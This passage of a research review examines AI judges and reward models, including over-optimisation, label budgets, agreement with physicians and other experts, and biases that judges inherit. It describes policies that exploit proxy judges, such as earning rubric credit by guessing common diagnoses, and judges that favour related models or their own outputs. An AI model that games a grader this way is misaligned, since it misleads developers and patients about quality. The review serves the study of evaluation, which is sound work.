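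They suggest that the cause is that stories improve gradually but can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which makes the expert's score collapse. An approximation based on small steps misses such a collapse, and a sample of the policy's current outputs may contain few signs that it is coming. A developer who monitors the correlation therefore also needs to check the expert's scores.

### Limits of the evidence

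Ye and Benton tried only two tasks and two pairs of models, and ran each method once or twice. Runs with the same data but different random seeds sometimes began to over-optimise at quite different points. Ye and Benton consider this variation small compared with the differences between methods. That is plausible for the difference between 35 and 80 per cent recovery, but not for that between 35 per cent with the rubrics and 39 per cent with the unmodified proxy on the plans.

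As in the experiments with gold models, the same model supplied the feedback and measured success, so full recovery means only that the policy's outputs scored as well with Opus as they would have after direct training. In the plan task, the expert and proxy also came from the same company and may share some preferences. This may partly explain why the unmodified proxy did so much better there, although Ye and Benton attribute it to Haiku being the stronger model.

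A human expert would also probably write less than Opus, which wrote a long critique of every output and explained its score each time. The expert would probably tire after a few dozen stories, and perhaps change their standards over several months. These experiments don't show how much of the benefit of written feedback would remain if a person wrote it.

### Choosing which outputs the expert judges

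So far the expert has graded outputs picked at random. Active learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by picking the most informative outputs to label. Ye and Benton tested this for their grading prompts by comparing random selection with two alternatives. One selected the stories for which the proxy's scores varied most over ten gradings, relative to their average. The other selected the stories on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same stories than between the selection methods' averages.

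Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, report that selection does help. Their policy, Llama 2 7B, wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. A GPT model stood in for the expert and graded a small number of these responses. The researchers trained a proxy on these grades and used it to score the rest. For each prompt, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

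With 1,700 expert gradings, training the policy on about 15,000 pairs labelled by the proxy improved it by more than one percentage point on two benchmarks. Using the expert's gradings directly, without a proxy, improved it by less than 0.1 points.

To choose the responses for grading, Chen and colleagues spread them out as evenly as possible. Each response or prompt has a position in the model's internal representation, and the method picks a set such that no remaining item is far from a selected one. They tried positions based on prompt and response together, and positions based on the prompt. These are the changes in benchmark scores with 1,700 gradings:

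| Benchmark | Score before training | Random selection | Spread over prompts and responses | Spread over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 3.15 | +1.18 | +1.24 | +1.33 |
| MMLU with five examples | 43.11 | +1.00 | +1.38 | +1.26 |
| MMLU without examples | 42.46 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.54 |

Selection improves results by at most about 0.4 points in this table, while the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 to 1.58 points. MMLU is also an odd test for a method that teaches a proxy to grade free-form responses, because it measures factual knowledge through multiple-choice questions. The proxy was more accurate on held-out gradings with 4,800 gradings than with 1,700, but the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller under all three methods. Chen and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, though these differences are also within the variation between runs.

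*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger effect. The team trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated the human rater with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen responses. A hundred small networks attached to the proxy then predicted which response in each possible pair the rater would prefer, and the rater saw the pair on which these predictions varied most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

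This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard pipeline that used 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. The new method also updated both proxy and policy after every 64 choices, while the standard pipeline collected all its choices on responses from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues attribute large gains to both selection and these frequent updates. They say earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five. They also predict that a million choices will one day match the results of a billion under the standard pipeline, but this prediction extrapolates the standard pipeline's curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested.

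The three studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Ye and Benton selected at most ten stories for a prompt, from a pool of about a hundred, so chance variation in the resulting prompt could easily hide any benefit. They didn't test selection for fine-tuning, which involves thousands of gradings. Chen et al. and Asghari et al. both used selected labels to change a proxy's weights, and had far more candidates to choose from.

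The selection rules also differed. Repeated gradings by a single proxy show how inconsistent it is, which may not reflect how much it could learn from the expert. Dividing the variation by the average score also favours low-scoring stories. For example, a story whose scores vary by 4 points around 40 ranks above one whose scores vary by 6 points around 70. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement among networks that had learned from the same choices, which should shrink as the expert's answers settle the question. Choosing the stories on which proxy and expert disagree saves no expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first.

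Theoretical work on this problem has continued. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies which comparisons most reduce uncertainty about the reward, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus that steers the policy towards responses that are uncertain but might be good. In practice, the company Skywork retrieves hard cases for its labelling pipeline. A developer who selects hard cases should also have the expert grade a random sample, because a proxy's error rate on outputs chosen for difficulty is weak evidence of its error rate on ordinary ones. The simple form of prediction-powered inference also requires a random sample.

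### Many weak labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how good each label should be. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this with yes/no versions of standard language tasks. They priced a correct label at 1 dollar and a weak label, from a small fine-tuned model, at 10 cents. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three tasks:

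| Budget | Accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, the developer can't buy enough correct labels for the model to learn the task, so it is best to buy only weak ones. With a medium budget, the model learns roughly what to do from the weak labels, and then improves with the correct ones. Even if 90 per cent of the labels are weak, they take up only about half the money at these prices. With a large budget, the weak labels hinder training.

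Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels on the examples the model was least sure about after its first stage of training. This raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at the $257 budget but made no difference at the two larger budgets. Adding two worked examples to every prompt helped more at the $65 budget, raising accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. Weak labels on these worked examples did little harm, but the quality of the labels used for training mattered a great deal.

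Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, about a thousand correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge stored in Llama 3 8B, while a few hundred elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service required. These results fit Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of powerful systems may want to buy fewer labels and spend more on each, although the three models differed in more than size.

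The prices leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that supplied the weak labels. At a dollar each, these would have cost more than any budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model represents cheap human annotators, who need no such training. If it represents a proxy trained by the developer, the expert labels used to train it have to come out of the same budget. Once the proxy exists, its labels cost very little, and the main decision is how to divide the expert's time between training the proxy, testing it and watching for over-optimisation.

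The tasks in this study were also much easier to label than the work developers need experts for. They had definite yes/no answers, and similar material is common in language models' training data. Mallen and Belrose note that they could not test what happens when a model has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time, because the benchmarks contain too many errors.

Later work has made the choice between labellers more flexible. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) treats it as an assignment problem, in which experts charge different fees and the developer decides who answers which question. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, prove a limit on the total losses of a simple linear learner that requests labels selectively under a fixed budget. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) gives a weak labeller a fixed number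 of attempts to divide among its problems. With 10,000 attempts, it can try each of 1,000 problems ten times, or each of the hardest 100 a hundred times. A weak labeller can therefore remain useful on difficult problems, provided someone can recognise its correct answers.

*REALM* (2026) deals with labels of mixed quality after the developer has bought them. During training, it estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to labels from unreliable ones. In tests with simulated annotators, its reliability estimate for those who answered almost at random stayed at zero on all five datasets, even when training lasted ten times as long as usual. Random answers are a favourable case because they contradict the other labels everywhere. An annotator who is wrong only about stories with sad endings would still look reliable overall.

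## Studies that compare AI judges with human experts

Most studies that use human specialists are simpler than those that use a model as a stand-in expert, because specialists can't grade 100,000 outputs as a model can. The specialists and an AI judge grade the same fixed set of outputs, and the researchers measure how often the two agree. Few of these studies go on to train a policy against the judge.

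Specialists also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with an expert should be compared with the agreement between two experts. Suppose two physicians each answer 90 per cent of yes/no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They then agree on 82 per cent of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that agrees with each physician on 82 per cent is as accurate as they are, provided its mistakes are independent of theirs. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90 per cent, so a judge can exceed the agreement between experts, which some researchers describe as a ceiling.

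### Physicians

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) drew on seven earlier studies in which 11 physicians had given 9,217 scores to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They had eight language models grade answers to five kinds of task using the original scoring rubrics. For the published and emergency cases, a judge's score counted as agreeing with the physicians' if the two were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5. For the other tasks, the scores could differ by up to 10 per cent of the maximum.

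| Task | Two physicians | Best of three proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions on managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Picking the best model for each task makes the AI judges look better than they are. On structured diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5 and Claude reached only 30 and 28 per cent. A single correction for harshness wouldn't help, because a model could be too harsh on one task and too lenient on another. Claude's scores averaged 71 per cent of the maximum on the published cases, compared with 88 for the physicians, but 82 per cent on the emergency cases, compared with 78 for the physicians.

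The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own hardware, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with the physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and on three of the five tasks it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians. For structured diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised agreement from 46 to 61 per cent. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead was less reliable, and lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76 to 67 per cent. Ye and Benton also found that fine-tuning worked better than examples in the prompt, but they needed thousands of gradings. Their proxy faced a much harder test, because it had to withstand a policy trained against it.

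High agreement was also easy to reach on the published cases, because the physicians' scores averaged 4.4 out of 5. A judge that gave every answer 4 points would have agreed with them at least about three-quarters of the time. The fine-tuned judge also did as well as the physicians on these cases by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. But the judge had an advantage where several physicians had graded an answer. Buckley and colleagues compared it with the score the physicians had settled on or with their average, which contains less random error than one physician's score, whereas they compared the physicians with one another individually. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, avoids this problem by comparing GPT-5 separately with each of two oncology fellows.

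Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, compared AI judges with two separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians in China. Each group decided whether 11 language models' answers to 250 medical cases met 30 criteria per case, which makes 82,500 yes/no decisions. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1. For the verdict "met",

F1 = 2 × (decisions on which both graders chose "met") / (first grader's "met" decisions + second grader's "met" decisions).

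Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for "not met", and it reaches 1 when the graders always agree. The two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 with each other. The judges' figures were:

| Judge | Agreement with first group | Agreement with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 |

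GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but it was much stricter, marking 37 per cent of the criteria as met, compared with 51 and 54 per cent for the two groups of physicians. The trained judge, which learned from about 52,000 decisions, agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other. Training would be expected to produce this result if it averaged out much of the individual physicians' random error. However, Zheng and colleagues excluded the 11 models from the training data but apparently not the 250 cases, so the judge may have learned how physicians applied the same criteria to other models' answers. Singh and colleagues' judges usually did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

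Zheng and colleagues took the macro-F1 metric from HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in May 2025. GPT-4.1 grades the answers using about 48,000 criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

### Dietitians, psychologists and other professionals

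In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4o had written one answer in each pair and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay people per field also took part.

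| Agreement between | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4's judgements were closer to those of lay people than to those of the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train such models mainly on lay people's preferences. The experts' explanations also describe problems that GPT-4 often overlooked. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes should have warned of the dangers of a ketogenic diet, and a psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to prefer more detailed answers, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm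 a patient.

The study is small, so a gain of 4 percentage points from the expert role may amount to a single question out of 25. GPT-4 is also an old model, although the newer judges in Buckley and colleagues' study still fell well short of physicians on some tasks.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI covered many more professions in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts in each one compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main results are based on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each of seven models. The team also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

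A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

agreement = average of (1 − |first grader's verdict − second grader's verdict|).

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about 5 points less than the 70.8 per cent agreement between two experts. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the grader exceeded chance by only about three-quarters as much as an expert did. A grader that called every comparison a tie would do better than chance. It would reach 60 per cent if experts called a fifth of the comparisons ties and a tie earned half credit whenever the expert preferred one side.

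The automated grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Buckley and colleagues looked for the same preference on four of their tasks and found no systematic sign of it.

### Errors that an average hides

High overall agreement can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose an expert grades 1,000 medical answers and accepts 700. Of the other 300, 40 contain dangerous advice, such as a harmful combination of drugs, and 260 have lesser faults. An AI judge grades the same answers:

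| Expert's verdict | Answers | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Reject for a lesser fault | 260 | 210 | 50 |
| Reject as dangerous | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |

The judge agrees with the expert 85 per cent of the time, yet it accepts three-quarters of the dangerous answers. Kappa and macro-F1 are better statistics than raw agreement, but they don't reveal the problem either, because they treat all rejections alike and most rejected answers have only lesser faults. Kappa is 0.64, and macro-F1 is 0.82, about the same as for Zheng and colleagues' trained judge. If the judge had caught every dangerous answer, overall agreement would have risen only to 88 per cent.

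A random sample of 200 answers would probably be too small to show how often the judge misses dangerous answers, because it would contain only about eight of them. A developer could estimate overall agreement to within about 5 percentage points, but the estimated share of dangerous answers that the judge misses could easily be off by 30 points. The expert therefore needs to grade extra answers chosen because they might be dangerous, and the developer should report those results separately.

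Buckley and colleagues found a milder form of this. Because most of the physicians' scores were high, they added copies of the answers with rarer scores to the training data. Without this step, the judge's agreement rate on the consultation notes stayed about the same, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge gave the most common scores too often.

An AI judge's agreement with experts on one criterion is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining several judges helped little. The paper recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately.

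Averages also hide disagreement between physicians. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, macro-F1 between the two groups fell below 0.6 in more than 28 per cent of cases for answers by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, but in less than 7 per cent for answers by the three models on which the physicians agreed most. The disputed answers were often broadly plausible but did not spell out when to seek emergency care, which drugs to avoid or how to follow up, which are among the most important details for safety.

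### When experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that differences in strictness between physicians explain little of their disagreement. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so correcting for each physician's habits would help very little. The criterion being applied explained 15.8 per cent. The rest varied from case to case, and neither the medical specialty nor the content of the text helped much to predict where physicians would disagree. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though only slightly, because these faults explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

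When experts disagree with no pattern that a proxy can detect, the proxy learns how common each verdict is. Suppose 70 per cent of physicians prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, which requires a score gap of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If 95 per cent prefer A, the gap is 2.94. The gap reflects how many physicians prefer A, not how much better A is. A small improvement that nearly every physician notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a life-saving one that only 70 per cent notice.

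Training on the majority's verdict works well if each expert is likely to be right. If three physicians each have an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing an error, a majority will notice it 90 per cent of the time. But if the error is subtle and each has only a 40 per cent chance, a majority will notice it 35 per cent of the time, while at least one physician will notice it 78 per cent of the time.

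When a dangerous error is easy to overlook, one physician's objection should prompt the others to look again. Accepting every objection without discussion would cause too many false alarms. If each physician wrongly objected to 5 per cent of good answers, 14 per cent would receive at least one objection. Buckley and colleagues trained their judge on the score the physicians had agreed on or, if there was none, on the score of one physician picked at random.

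Experts who disagree about standards may still disagree after discussing them. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their judge inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians who scored its training data. They suggest training another version on scores from a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists, to test whether a study's conclusions depend on who did the grading.

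An AI judge can also match the experts' level of agreement because the experts start to agree less with one another. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by a language model when both are used to rank the same AI-generated clinical notes. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician and the model. In the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and the model. As the notes improved, most scores bunched near the maximum, so tiny differences decided the rankings. Agreement between clinicians and the model rose somewhat, but agreement between clinicians fell by more.

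### Doubts about human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that human labels are too unreliable to test AI judges. They cite two well-known datasets in which annotators agreed only 66 and 63 per cent of the time. They also say people miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs.

Feng and colleagues' alternative needs no labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares every pair among six answers, in both orders. They measure the share of pairs on which the judge's preference depends on the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A scores badly on this second measure. Even the best models gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. When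 the researchers tested people in the same way on complex tasks, the figure was 33 per cent.

But a consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures, even if it chose long, dangerous answers over short, safe ones. Only somebody who recognises the danger could expose this mistake. Feng and colleagues also defend their measures by showing correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two labelled benchmarks, which would mean little if the labels were worthless. Consistency checks are a cheap way to rule out bad judges, but expert labels are still necessary to identify good ones. The criticism does apply to errors that the labellers share, and Szymanski and colleagues' results suggest that lay people and GPT-4 may make many of the same errors.

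### Annotations in the prompt or in the weights

Developers can train a judge on human annotations or put the annotations into its prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on privacy. Its 599 annotators were not domain experts but people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. The researchers argue that human judgement partly defines what counts as a privacy violation, which makes lay annotators easier to justify here than in medicine.

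The annotators read scenarios in which an AI assistant had to send a message or take a similar action. They compared two possible responses, marked whether each one leaked private information or omitted something the task required, and explained their choice. The researchers then trained three small policies by reinforcement learning. In one version, an unmodified language model compared the policy's new responses with the annotations for that scenario in its prompt. In the other, they first trained the model to predict the annotators' verdicts across all training scenarios, and it then judged new responses without seeing any annotations. The table gives the share of responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything:

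| Policy | Before training | Judge trained on annotations | Judge with annotations in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Putting annotations in the judge's prompt worked better for all three policies, but the two judges didn't have the same information. The prompted judge could use the written explanations and the omission labels, while the researchers left both out of the other judge's training. They excluded omissions because annotators had marked too few of them. The two stronger models that evaluated the results also had human annotations in their prompts, which may have favoured the policies trained in a similar way. Keeping annotations in the prompt also requires new ones for every training scenario, whereas a trained judge can grade scenarios that nobody has annotated.

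The two judges also handle disagreement differently. The trained judge learns from the average vote, on a scale from −2 to +2. If one annotator clearly prefers the first response (+2), another slightly prefers it (+1) and a third clearly prefers the second (−2), the average is 0.33. One slight preference and two ties give the same average, so it doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed strongly or had little preference. The other judge's prompt keeps each annotator's verdict and explanation separate.

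### Agreement and optimisation

On new scenarios, Tamber and colleagues' trained judges predicted the annotators' preferences with 77 to 83 per cent accuracy, up from 43 to 52 per cent before training. The policies trained against these judges leaked less, but they omitted necessary information in 59 to 62 per cent of responses, up from 41 to 53 per cent, an increase that could not be seen from the judges' accuracy.

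Most of the medical and professional judges were never tested this way. The closest case is GDPval, in which Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts at each task. This and a better prompt together raised by 5 percentage points the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work. But choosing among four attempts is very mild optimisation, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompt.

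Reinforcement learning also gives a judge harder comparisons than most agreement studies do, because the judge has to choose between similar outputs from one policy. Feng and colleagues found roughly three times as much inconsistency when all six answers came from the same model as when they came from six different ones. Even very high agreement may not carry over to other outputs. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with eight trained annotators on 95 per cent of 3,864 items, but all the responses came from a single model, and the paper cautions against assuming the judge would be as reliable on others.

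Even a judge that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would reward a policy for exploiting weaknesses in the rubric. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of published cases and graded its answers with their fine-tuned judge. GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among ten possibilities in 42 per cent of cases, but put it first in only 12 per cent. A policy trained on a rubric that gives credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list could therefore earn high scores by guessing common diagnoses, without learning to use the rest of the patient's history.

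## Experiments and audits: what a judge takes over from other models

Developers usually build an AI judge from a pretrained language model, and often train it on another model's labels or put graded examples into its prompt. Each of these sources can introduce errors that the expert never made. Judges that share a source also tend to make the same errors, so they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

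### Labels from another model

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested a single step of this kind. They had two sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5 label texts for four tasks. They then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model that sorts texts into categories, on up to 5,000 of these labels per task, and trained it separately on gold labels for comparison. They ran each experiment five times. The table shows average accuracy followed by macro-F1, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones:

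| Task | Gold labels | Labels from the 3-billion-parameter model | Labels from the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% / 93.8 | 93.3% / 93.3 | 93.0% / 92.9 |
| Product descriptions | 96.3% / 96.2 | 66.1% / 66.6 | 92.7% / 92.9 |
| Political statements | 83.6% / 79.4 | 66.0% / 41.9 | 71.5% / 60.6 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1% / 75.2 | 86.9% / 65.2 | 83.9% / 56.5 |

On product descriptions, training on the smaller model's labels reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.26 to 66.05 per cent. With the larger model's labels, accuracy fell only to 92.74 per cent, so the 30-point drop mainly shows the risk of using a weak labeller. On the tweets, however, the larger model's labels produced the less accurate classifier, although that classifier's accuracy also varied a lot between runs.

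With the larger model's labels for the tweets, macro-F1 fell by 19 points and accuracy by only 7. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the labelling model and the classifier did consistently worse on rare categories. For example, if the labelling model misses most of the medical answers that contain dangerous advice, the next judge has few answers labelled as dangerous to learn from.

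Accuracy also levelled off earlier with AI labels than with gold ones, which Lu and Smith attribute to the labelling model's systematic errors.

Lu and Smith tried two ways of finding doubtful labels from the larger model and replacing them with human ones. The first replaced the labels about which the model was least certain. Accuracy rose slightly on film reviews but fell slightly on the other three tasks. The second had the model label each text several times with different worked examples in its prompt, and replaced every label that changed. This recovered between 57 and 84 per cent of the lost accuracy. Lu and Smith write in their introduction that neither method made the classifier more stable, but in their results repeated labelling made it much more stable on two of the tasks. On political statements, the share of texts that received the same answer in all five runs rose from 30 to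 82 per cent, about the same as with gold labels.

The model's own uncertainty may have been a poor guide to its errors because a model can be confident and wrong. Changing the worked examples in the prompt reveals labels that depend on which examples were used. Neither method would catch a mistake that the model makes confidently every time. Some of the improvement must also come simply from having more human labels.

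### Examples in the judge's prompt

A prompted judge can become biased even if every example in its prompt has the right verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had one model answer questions about short videos and another, Llama 3.1 8B, accept or reject each answer by comparing it with a reference. The judge's prompt contained four graded examples, and the researchers varied how many of them were acceptances. They kept the answers the same, so only the prompt could change the verdicts. Two people also graded 200 answers from each of two datasets, with Claude Opus 4.7 settling their disagreements. They accepted 56.5 per cent of the answers in the first dataset. These are the judge's results on the same answers:

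| Acceptances among the four examples | Answers accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| Two | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| Two (other examples) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's in one dataset and 19.5 points higher in the other. Three rejections among the examples caused no comparable drop in either dataset.

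The judge's total number of mistakes hardly changed, at 73 with the lenient examples and between 63 and 82 with the others. But with the lenient examples, nearly all its mistakes were wrong acceptances, whereas with the others it made about as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections. A developer who looked only at percent agreement would have missed this change. The acceptance rate would have revealed it, but not that even the apparently unbiased judge was wrong about nearly a third of the answers.

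Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so lenient examples strengthen that tendency, while strict ones must first offset it. This explanation is uncertain, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. They also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the lenient set had a different mix of question types. Another test, with a single example in the prompt, supports the direction of the effect but not its size. An even stronger skew towards rejection might still make a judge too strict.

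Balancing the examples and averaging over several sets of them prevents the bias with little effort. If an expert approves most outputs, a few gradings picked at random will be mostly approvals, and it is easy to forget to balance them.

### Values from the base model

Two judges trained on exactly the same labels can also differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, such as one asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. They then looked at how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower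 than the Gemma-based models did. When the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. When they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap.

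Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed markedly. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's values as well.

The same difference appears in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give these words before any preference training. It probably survives that training because few comparisons in the data depend on whether freedom matters more than love, so a reward model's scores for such words still reflect what it learned in pretraining.

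If two reward models learn from the same people's choices and rank a pair of answers differently, at least one of them must be wrong about what those people prefer. Christian and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which, because they did not put the same questions to people. The experiment was also narrow, since it tested only one-word answers, and the effect was of medium size. Still, the amount of data needed to override a base model's preferences is discouraging for developers who rely on experts. Ye and Benton's smallest budget began with 3,000 gradings, which might leave many of those preferences in place, although the gradings included written critiques. Changing the base model from one generation of labels to the next could also change a judge's values, even if the labels stayed the same.

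### Judges that favour related models

*Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases where one language model writes the training data for a policy and a related model judges that policy. The data generator and the judge may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family. In the experiments, judges favoured policies trained on data from related models, and this bias was harder to detect than those already known.

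Suppose model X writes the training stories for one policy and model Y writes them for another, and an expert finds the two policies equally good. If X is also the judge, it may prefer the policy that has picked up X's writing habits. The developer would then wrongly conclude that X writes better training data, but might have concluded the opposite with Y as judge.

Developers seldom publish enough about their training data to show which models are related. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore looked for signs of dependence in the mistakes of 18 models from six families. They measured how often two models both failed a question, beyond what its difficulty would predict, and gave easy questions more weight. If two models each fail 10 per cent of questions of a given difficulty, they would both fail 1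 per cent if their errors were independent. If they both fail 4 per cent, the excess is 3 percentage points. The researchers also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option, beyond what that option's popularity with other models would predict.

Three of the models then judged the others' answers to new questions. Kuai and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing how often a judge's approvals were correct for one model with how often they were correct overall. If 85 per cent of the answers a judge approves are correct, but only 75 per cent of those from a particular model, the judge over-endorses that model by 10 percentage points. Judges tended to over-endorse models that shared their mistakes, with rank correlations of 0.508 and 0.520 for the two measures of dependence. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457.

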